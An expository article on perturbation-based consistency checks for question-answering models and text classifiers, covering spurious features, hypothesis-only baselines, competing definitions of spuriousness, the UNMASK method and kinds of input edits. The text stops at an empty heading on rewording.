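# Perturbation-based consistency checks for explaining question-answering models and text classifiers

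## Why accuracy does not show how a model reaches its answers

Perturbation-based consistency checks test a machine-learning model by deliberately changing its input (a perturbation). The tester states beforehand what should happen to the answer, or to an explanation of the answer, and then compares the results from before and after the change. Researchers apply these checks to question-answering models and text classifiers, mainly to find out whether a model depends on a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the data but should not decide it. Accuracy, the usual measure of such models, cannot show whether a model does this, partly because of what the models do and partly because of how people collect the data.

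### The models and their data

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list. Given a film review, a sentiment classifier might return 0.92 for "positive" and 0.08 for "negative". The probabilities add up to 1, and the label with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

Much of the work on spurious features concerns one classification task, natural language inference. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier has to judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with one example of each label:

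- Entailment (definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral (might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Their dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), holds 570,152 such pairs. The premises are photo captions, and about 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected MultiNLI (MNLI) in much the same way for *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It holds 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English.

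A reading-comprehension model takes a question and a passage and returns a span of consecutive words from the passage. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?", for example, is the span "gravity", from a paragraph that describes precipitation as falling under gravity. HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and the sentences that supply those facts are marked. To name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple", a reader has to find the singer's name in one paragraph and his earlier band, Malfunkshun, in the other. Some questions need only one paragraph, including most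 of the 18,089 training questions that Yang and colleagues set apart.

A visual question-answering model takes an image and a question and returns a short answer. The main early dataset, VQA, has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, and Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gathered ten people's answers to each question. People disagree about whether a wall is white or off-white, so the scoring gives partial credit:

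accuracy of an answer = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An answer that two of the ten people gave earns two thirds of a point. Many early models treated the task as classification. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) examined a 2017 network that chooses among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data.

A language model can do all of these tasks from a written instruction, the prompt, without task-specific training. For example, the prompts in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) contain an image, a question, a list of options and an instruction to reply with only the letter of one option. A program then compares that letter with the correct one.

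### What held-out accuracy measures

Researchers set part of the data aside before training a model, then report the share of answers it gets right on this held-out test set. This guards against memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training examples would fail on new ones. To keep the sets separate, Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned whole Wikipedia articles to the training, development and test sets of SQuAD, and Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption in SNLI in a single set.

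Neither precaution removes a cue that runs through the whole collection. Workers from the same pool, following the same instructions, wrote the hypotheses in SNLI's training and test sets. If 80% of the training pairs that contain some word are labeled "contradiction", then about 80% of the test pairs that contain it will be too, and a model that has learned this association will be more accurate on both sets.

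It is easy to write down how much a cue can earn. Take a model that looks at one property c of the input, say the first three words of a question, and always gives the most frequent answer y for that value of c. Its expected accuracy on a test set from the same source is

accuracy = Σ P(c) × max P(y | c)

where the sum runs over all values of c and the maximum over all answers. Nothing else about the input enters the formula. A second model might read the whole question, look at the picture and arrive at the same total, and the score would not distinguish the two. Mudrakarta and colleagues put the condition this way: high accuracy indicates a good model only if the test set represents the real task. A random split guarantees that the test set represents the dataset, which is a weaker thing.

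### Questions that need no image

The best-known figures come from the VQA dataset. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a ..." gives 87% accuracy, without using the image or the rest of the question. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". "Yes" is so often right because the workers who wrote the questions could see the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one.

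A trained model can learn many such regularities at once. Goyal and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone, and it reached 48.2% accuracy, against 27.4% for answering "yes" to everything. A similar network that also received the image reached 54.4%, about six points more. In earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues, people who answered without seeing the picture scored 40.8%, while the best question-only network scored 50.4%. The people presumably had at least as much common sense as the network, but they had not trained on hundreds of thousands of VQA answers, which probably accounts for most of the gap.

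Goyal and colleagues then collected, for most questions, a second photograph that resembled the first but called for a different answer. On the enlarged dataset, the accuracy of the network with the image fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and that of the 2016 VQA challenge winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the models had learned language biases. The question-only network, which receives no photographs, also lost 6.8 points, so its loss cannot be explained by the new photographs being harder to interpret.

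These are old models, but the same weakness appears in recent benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks, removing the visual input without telling the models it was missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy. That ratio does not correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items, so it overstates how often the models can infer the answer from the wording. A second experiment is harder to explain by luck. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Without ever receiving an X-ray, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and the average radiologist on the held-out test set.

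A benchmark can be designed so that models rarely succeed without the intended input. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, one model scores 53.6% with the images. Without them, it scores 6.6% and passes only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts.

### Classifiers that see half of the input

For natural language inference, the corresponding control is to hide the premise. The task should then be impossible, or nearly so, because whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption depends on the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, a simple classifier that works from the words and adjacent word pairs in a text. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018)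 did the same with a neural network. The baseline in the table always gives the most frequent label.

| Test data | Baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | about 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | about 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested their network on ten datasets. It clearly beat the baseline on six and did no better than it on the other four. On one of the six, it also beat the best published result from models that saw both sentences (86.6% against 80.6%).

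Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are associated with contradictions, and general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailments. Neutral hypotheses often add a reason or purpose, and they tend to be longer. Workers had to write three sentences per caption, and they seem to have fallen into habits of negating something, generalising something or inventing a motive. Some of these habits may come from the example about two dogs in their instructions, which contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Such cues also persist in pairs written by language models, on which *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy.

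Some of this accuracy is legitimate. One of the ten datasets contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and a model could reasonably lean towards accepting it on general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues allow for that case, but they worry about accuracy that comes from accidental statistical patterns in the data.

To study models that also see the premise, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into Easy pairs, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard pairs, which it had not. DIIN, the strongest of three inference models from that period, scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. Gururangan and colleagues took the gap as a sign of heavy dependence on the cues. The gap is suggestive, but pairs with an obvious hypothesis may also be easier for a model that reasons properly from both sentences,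 and DIIN must have used some information from the premise to score 72.7% on pairs where the hypothesis misled fastText. A hypothesis-only classifier proves that the dataset contains a usable cue, but finding out whether another model uses that cue requires an experiment on that model.

Cleaning the data does not solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels instead.

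### The general form of a consistency check

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "The man is not holding an instrument" as a contradiction. Changing the hypothesis to "The man's hands are empty" removes the word "not" but leaves the correct label the same. If the prediction changes, that is some evidence that the original prediction depended on "not", though the rewording changed other words as well.

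Every consistency check has this structure. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and t(x) for the perturbed input. Before running the model, the tester fixes a relation R that f(x) and f(t(x)) ought to satisfy, and then counts how often it fails over n inputs:

violation rate = (number of inputs for which R fails) / n

When R requires the two answers to be the same, the violation rate equals the flip rate, which is the share of perturbed inputs on which the model's answer differs from its original answer. The tester often needs to know only how the two answers should relate, not the right answer to x. The perturbation can also separate a cue from the content it usually accompanies, whereas a test set contains whatever correlations are in the data. However, passing the check shows little by itself, because a model that answers "yes" to everything has a flip rate of zero.

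The simplest check compares a model's predictions on an input and on an edited copy. Mudrakarta and colleagues used a photograph of a building and the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", which the 2017 VQA network correctly answered with "very". When they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", the network still answered "very", although its answer should have changed.

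A tester can also keep the image or passage unchanged and ask a second question whose answer follows from the answer to the first. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, generated such questions automatically. In one of their examples, a VQA model with a counting module answers "1" to "How many birds?", then "no" to "Is there 1 bird?" and "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?". The first answer is correct, so the model would have scored 100% on a test set containing only that question.

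A consistency check can also compare explanations instead of answers. Mudrakarta and colleagues computed an attribution for the question about the bricks, a score for each word's influence on the prediction, and only a few words such as "how" and "bricks" scored high. If the scores are right, changing the low-scoring words should not change the answer. The answer stayed the same even for "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building". The explanation matches the model's behaviour here, and both show that the model ignores words that matter to the question's meaning. A check can also compare two explanations. If someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, and the answer stays "very" but the highest score moves from "how" to "building", then the first set of scores is not a general account of how the network handles that question.

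## What a spurious feature is and when a model relies on one

Before requiring two answers to agree, a tester has to know whether the change to the input should affect the answer. Sometimes this is obvious. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", which predicts a positive film review because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, although the name itself expresses no praise. The paper also discusses classifiers that flag toxic comments. These may learn to treat the names of ethnic groups as abuse, because the names are common in comments that harass those groups. Negation in natural language inference is a harder case. "Not" predicts contradiction partly because of crowdworkers' habits, but ignoring the word would mean misreading the hypothesis. Published definitions of a spurious feature classify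 these cases differently.

### Correlation with a single word

The broadest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They assume that in a language-understanding task no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. With K labels, this means that

P(y | word) = 1/K

for every word and every label, and any departure counts as spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word does occur mostly in positive reviews, and someone who only wanted accurate predictions could reasonably use it. But competent readers know that "amazing" also turns up in sarcastic and negated sentences, so they don't decide on that word alone. Gardner and colleagues want data that test this competence, and they therefore put "amazing" in the same class as "Spielberg".

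They also provide a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences carry a given label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is 1/3 for the three labels of SNLI. Suppose that 40% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions. With 100 occurrences z is 1.4, which could easily be chance, and with 10,000 it is 14. The cut-off is about 5 after a correction for testing SNLI's 28,000 different words. A very large number of words exceed it, including some that look harmless: "for" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

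Collecting more data does not remove this kind of bias. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who starts from balanced examples but discards a fraction r of the negative examples that contain "amazing". Of the remaining examples with "amazing", a share of 1/(2 − r) are positive, or 67% if r is one half. This share does not depend on how many examples the writer produces, so a larger sample only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

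By this definition, "Spielberg", "not" and the name of an ethnic group are all spurious, along with most other frequent words. The definition may be a sensible standard for a dataset, but it doesn't help much in designing a consistency check, because it doesn't distinguish words like "not", whose replacement should reverse the label, from words like "Spielberg", whose replacement should leave it unchanged.

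### Predictions that should stay the same

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the change itself. Let Z be some information that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film. Z can still influence the text X, since reviews of comedies mention comedy actors. Write X(z) for the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

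f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

apart from exceptions of probability zero. In one of their examples, changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a review changes the predicted star rating, so the predictor is not invariant to genre.

Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of Z to the analyst. Using genre to predict a rating may be reasonable in some applications but not others. They call an association "purely spurious" if, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not influence would be enough to estimate the label. Such associations can arise from a common cause, for example if people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothing. They can also arise from selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then horror will predict high ratings in that dataset.

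An ordinary dataset can sometimes refute invariance but cannot confirm it, because it never contains the same review written about both a comedy and a romance. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer settles on a rating and then writes, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. For a toxicity classifier with that causal structure, harmless comments that mention an ethnic group should get the same distribution of scores as harmless comments that don't. This condition is the fairness criterion called equalized odds. A predictor can satisfy it and still change its output when Z changes in an individual text, so testers edit texts directly.

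Under the invariance test, "Spielberg" is a spurious feature and "amazing" is not, because replacing the director's name should not change the predicted sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "awful" should. Negation is not spurious either, since a model that gave the same answer with and without "not" would be useless for inference.

### How the two definitions come apart

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses an artificial grammar to show that neither definition implies the other. Every sentence has a subject, a linking phrase and a description, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. Then "pizza" correlates with positive sentiment, but the label is invariant to the word because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would never change a sentence's sentiment.

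For the opposite case, suppose the grammar produces these four forms equally often:

- is delicious (positive)
- isn't disappointing (positive)
- is disappointing (negative)
- isn't delicious (negative)

Half of the sentences with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of the sentences with "delicious". Neither word alone predicts the label, so the data pass Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet adding or removing the negation always reverses the sentiment.

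Perfect balance of this kind is very unlikely outside a toy grammar. Almost every word in a real dataset will correlate with some label, and Eisenstein concludes that the useful targets are words that correlate with the label even though, on a plausible causal account of the task, changing them would not change the label. Finding those words takes knowledge of the task, which people seem to have for single words. When Wang and Culotta had two annotators sort strongly predictive words into spurious and genuine ones, the annotators agreed about 96% of the time. Negation remains awkward because, as Eisenstein points out, neither definition gives any reason to treat "isn't" differently from "delicious" in his grammar, yet researchers complain about models that associate negation with a label and rarely about models that do the same with "delicious".

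### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by defining two probabilities for a feature. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this makes nearly every feature slightly spurious, since context can modify almost anything, and in practice they reserve the term for features with low sufficiency.

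"Spielberg" is low on both sufficiency and necessity, while "not" is low on sufficiency but often high on necessity. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", but with "not" blanked out, the label is impossible to determine. Context can change whether a word or phrase matters. A film title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but it is relevant in "This movie was on a similar level as *Titanic*".

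As with "Spielberg", replacing the name of one ethnic or religious group with another's usually leaves the correct label unchanged. Deleting the name or replacing it with some other noun can change the correct label. For example, "Muslims are all thieves" is no longer abusive if "Muslims" is replaced with "Burglars".

A model can therefore properly depend on a spurious feature. In this field, a model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays as fixed as possible. Reliance on "Spielberg" is nearly always a fault. Reliance on "not" is a fault only when the model does not use the words that "not" combines with, for example if it predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears. To detect this fault, the tester has to keep "not" and change the context so that the correct label changes, or remove "not" and rewrite the rest so that the correct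 label stays the same. Just deleting "not" cannot reveal the fault, because a good model's answer should change too.

### Association and accuracy as evidence

An association between a feature and a label in the data is the weakest evidence that a model relies on the feature. The model may not have learned the association, especially if the feature is rare or other features predict the label better. An association can also be specific to one way of collecting text. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are associated with contradictions in crowdsourced inference data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

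Gardner and colleagues looked for such associations in ALBERT, a small language model, after training it on SNLI. They gave it one word at a time as either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave entailment 14.7 percentage points more probability for its high-z words than for its low-z words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 points for neutral. The model had therefore learned the associations in some form. But one-word inputs are very different from the training data, and Gardner and colleagues warn that the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

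Better evidence that a model relies on a spurious feature is that it makes more mistakes on ordinary texts where the feature points to the wrong label. Wang and Culotta split test data by whether the feature points to the right or wrong label. The wrong-label group includes negative reviews that contain "Spielberg" and positive reviews that contain "Seagal", the name of an actor associated with bad films in the data. A classifier that uses these names should be less accurate on this group than on reviews where the names point to the right label.

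But as with the Easy and Hard pairs of SNLI, the two groups contain different texts, and one group may simply be harder. Joshi and colleagues show how large this problem can be. They trained two language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, on MNLI and tested whether the models predict entailment just because a hypothesis repeats the words of its premise. One set of test pairs came from HANS, a 2019 collection built to expose this error. The other consisted of MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

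| Model | Test pairs | Accuracy on entailments | Accuracy on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% |
| BERT-base | MNLI, high overlap | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI, high overlap | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to have a serious problem on HANS and almost none on MNLI. Recognizing the non-entailments in HANS requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive ("The senators were helped by the managers"). Some of the errors probably come from unfamiliar grammar, but we can't tell how many from an accuracy gap.

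### Accuracy on other question-answering datasets

Many researchers use a still more indirect measure. They test a model on a dataset from a different source than its training data, and take high accuracy as a sign that the model has not learned quirks of the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for reading comprehension in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*.

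They used ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on the Hugging Face website. These are models of the BERT type and similar ones, far smaller than current language models. Earlier work had documented several shortcuts in such models, and the study covers five:

- choosing an answer that shares words with the question
- choosing an answer close to the question's words in the passage
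- matching rare keywords between question and answer
- preferring answers of a certain length
- choosing the first entity of the right type, such as the first person after "Who"

For each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, and measured a model's reliance as the relative drop in accuracy from the first part to the second. They then ranked the ten models by average reliance and by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

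Accuracy on TriviaQA agreed best with the reliance ranking, with τ above 0.8. For the other datasets, τ was a little under 0.8 on AdversarialQA and NewsQA, 0.70 on SQuAD's own validation set, 0.25 on SearchQA and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. T5-Large was the best model on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy drops by an average of 4.65% when the shortcuts don't apply, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model, a version of ELECTRA-Large.

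One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured how much it relied on shortcuts when answering SQuAD's validation questions. The average drop was 3.17% after training on SQuAD, between 2.8% and 3.3% for AdversarialQA, NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, and over 15% for TriviaQA and SearchQA. A model could therefore do well on a new dataset by using the same shortcut. TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking models but one of the two worst for training them, so it can be a useful test without being free of shortcuts.

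The finding about SearchQA and NaturalQuestions is a useful warning, but the finer comparisons are fragile. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the results for AdversarialQA and SQuAD's own validation set differ in the order of only one or two of them. The measure of reliance is also an accuracy gap, so it has the same weakness as other such gaps. By far the largest drops, from 10% to 17%, are for answer length. The study counts an answer as correct only if it matches exactly, and a model has more chances to get a boundary wrong in a long answer, whether or not it has learned to prefer short ones.

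### Editing the feature out: UNMASK

Editing the feature out of a text lets each input serve as its own control, so the general difficulty of the text cancels out. Comparing the model's probabilities for a label before and after the edit is also more sensitive than counting errors, because the probability can move well before the predicted label flips. However, the edit may have changed something besides the feature.

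In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the whole sequence from association to edit. They apply it to two older, fairly small models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, each trained on MNLI with three random seeds.

GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches, without their labels, and suggests superficial patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. For negation, the line checks whether the hypothesis contains a listed word, such as "never", "no", "not" or "isn't". Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code for mistakes, and GPT-4o corrects them. Removing duplicates and faulty patterns reduces the 625 suggestions to 172.

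**Testing the association.** The program runs each pattern on the 5,000 pairs and computes an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label when the feature is present) / (odds of the label when it is absent)

Of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, 53% are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs. The odds of contradiction are therefore 1.13 and 0.39, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. A pattern passes the filter if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant, first in 70% of the data and then again in the remaining 30%. From the patterns that passed, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

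The next step, screening, uses pairs that contain the feature but for which the label associated with it is wrong. A pattern moves on to the editing step if the model predicts that label more often on these pairs than on a control group without the feature. This is the same kind of evidence as an accuracy gap. All ten patterns passed the screening on both models.

GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the feature while keeping the label the same. It is instructed not to simply replace a listed word with an unlisted synonym. The program reruns the Python line to confirm that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the intended label. If the rewrite fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

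**Measuring the shift.** For each pair j, with y as the associated label,

Δpⱼ = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair)

If the probability of contradiction falls from 0.90 to 0.82, the shift is −8 percentage points. UNMASK counts a feature as confirmed if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift on BERT, points | Confirmed on |
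|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over 50% of words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
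| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
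| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten features on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result for every seed. It did not confirm the feature with the highest odds ratio on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it, and the RoBERTa results support this conclusion. Removing "no" or "none" from pairs with "there" or "is" in the premise produced a shift close to zero on RoBERTa (p = 0.91 in the seed they report in detail), though the feature had passed the screening.

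The result for the feature with the odds ratio of 10.01 is much less clear. Its average shift on BERT, −7.4 points, is larger than that of two features that UNMASK confirmed. UNMASK did not confirm it because only 27 edited pairs were available. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed, but they still conclude that the model probably does not use the feature. "Not confirmed" would be a safer description, and more edited pairs could settle the question.

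### The sentiment result

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on BERT classifiers for film reviews, using IMDB, which contains full reviews, and SST-2, whose texts are about 19 tokens long. The ten features for each dataset were lists of sentiment words. One IMDB list is "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible", and 84% of the reviews that contain one of these words are negative. They had enough examples to test eight of the IMDB features and five of the SST-2 features. UNMASK confirmed none of them, and the average shifts were −0.67 points for IMDB and −0.26 points for SST-2.

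Ravuru and Srivastava expected this. They argue that sentiment words are not shortcuts, because they are what the task is about, and that the zero shows the verification step filters them out correctly. They also write that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, but that doesn't follow from the experiment. An edit that removes "terrible" has to leave the review negative, so other words must still express the reviewer's opinion.

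Suppose a classifier only counts negative words. Each one adds 1 to a score s, and the probability of a negative label is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a review with ten negative words, the probability is 0.99995. Removing one of them lowers it to 0.99988, a drop of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. UNMASK would report that the classifier does not exploit the removed word, even though the classifier uses only such words. An average IMDB review has 231 tokens, so removing one word usually leaves plenty of other evidence.

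Another experiment in the same study suggests that BERT does rely on these features. Ravuru and Srivastava removed all eight IMDB features together using LEACE, a method that erases the information about chosen features from a model's internal representation. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure may have destroyed more than those eight word lists, but the drop would be surprising if BERT ignored what they have in common. The edits support only the conclusion that BERT's predictions survive the loss of particular sentiment words when the rest of the review still expresses the same sentiment. Testing whether "terrible" is enough to make BERT predict a negative label would require keeping the word and changing the review's sentiment, as in "far from terrible".

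The toxicity results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation that the verification step filters out words that belong to the task. On CivilComments, a large set of online comments, UNMASK confirmed all ten features on both models. Removing the names of religious groups lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 43 points in one training run, and removing ethnic, religious or racial group names lowered it by 52. The largest shift, 67 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are about as relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to a negative review, yet UNMASK lists them as spurious features. The shift measures how much a model relies on a feature under a particular kind of edit. Whether that reliance is a fault depends on the judgement that Eisenstein asks for, which UNMASK leaves to GPT-4o when GPT-4o suggests the patterns.

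### How far the edits isolate the feature

When several of the ten features occur in one input, UNMASK's standard procedure removes them together and attributes the resulting shift to each one. The features overlap considerably. Any pair with "is" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis also has a negation in the hypothesis, and the three measures of shared words describe much the same thing. The nine confirmed features therefore can't be counted as nine separate dependencies, and Ravuru and Srivastava say that each shift is an upper limit on what the feature contributes by itself. In the toxicity data, an edit that removes a group's name may also remove an insult. On this data they tried a stricter version that removes one feature and leaves the others, and nine of the ten features, all but interjections, still passed on BERT.

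The edits must also keep the label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 did, including 45 of the 50 inference pairs. The five inference pairs that failed were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". Even a few such errors could matter. If a tenth of the edited contradictions had really become neutral, and BERT's probability of contradiction correctly fell by 50 points for those pairs alone, the average shift would be −5 points and the feature could count as confirmed. RoBERTa provides a partial check because it received the same edits. Where its probabilities hardly moved, changed labels are unlikely to explain the shift on BERT.

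Shared words are the most difficult feature to isolate. In 88.5% of the entailment pairs, the two sentences have more than two words in common, and reducing that to two requires rewriting much of the pair. The new version may be a harder inference, so even a model that had never learned the shortcut might be less confident. Rewriting an equal amount of text while keeping the shared words would show how much of the 15-point shift comes from the rewriting. Some support for these features comes from outside the edits. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to discount the confirmed features, its accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to as much as 65.0%.

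## Kinds of perturbation and the answer each should produce

The relation that a consistency check should require between f(x) and f(t(x)), the model's outputs before and after the edit, depends on what the edit does to the correct answer. Most tests use one of four kinds of edit:

- Rewording: the edit expresses the same thing in other words. The answer should not change, so f(t(x)) = f(x).
- Irrelevant addition: the edit inserts something that has no bearing on the question. Again, f(t(x)) = f(x).
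- Minimal change of meaning: a small edit makes a different answer y′ correct. The tester writes y′ down beforehand and requires f(t(x)) = y′.
- Removal of needed information: the edit makes the question unanswerable. The model should reply that there is no answer or, if it has no such option, give its original answer a lower probability than before.

CheckList, a widely used toolkit introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), groups tests slightly differently. It borrows from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs without looking at its code. A minimum functionality test is a set of very simple inputs with known labels, such as "I didn't love the food" for a sentiment classifier. It involves no perturbation. An invariance test applies an edit that should not change the prediction, so it covers both rewording and irrelevant additions. A directional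 expectation test specifies how the output may change. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. A tester can run invariance and directional tests on unlabeled tweets.

### Two ways to fail

Over-sensitivity means changing the answer when the correct answer has not changed. Over-stability means keeping the answer when the correct answer has changed or can no longer be known. A single bad habit can produce both. Take this invented passage and question:

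Passage: Ada Brandt set up Linden's art museum in 1921. Her brother Karl designed the building.

Question: Who founded the art museum in Linden?

Suppose a model picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returns the first name in it. The first sentence shares "art", "museum", "in" and "Linden", and the second shares only "the". The model answers "Ada Brandt", which is correct. One edit of each kind gives these results:

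| Kind of edit | Edit | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "founded" becomes "established" in the question | Ada Brandt | Ada Brandt |
| Irrelevant addition | the passage gains "Paul Meyer founded the art museum in Hamburg." | Ada Brandt | Paul Meyer |
| Change of meaning | "founded" becomes "designed" in the question | Karl | Ada Brandt |
| Removal | "set up" becomes "visited" in the passage | none | Ada Brandt |

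The sentence about Hamburg shares five words with the question, one more than the sentence about Linden, so the model switches to it, which is over-sensitivity. After either the change of meaning or the removal, the first sentence still shares the most words with the question, so the model repeats its old answer, which is over-stability. The rewording doesn't expose the problem, because the rest of the question still leads the model to the right sentence. A tester who tried only synonyms would conclude that this model understands the passage.

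### Rewording

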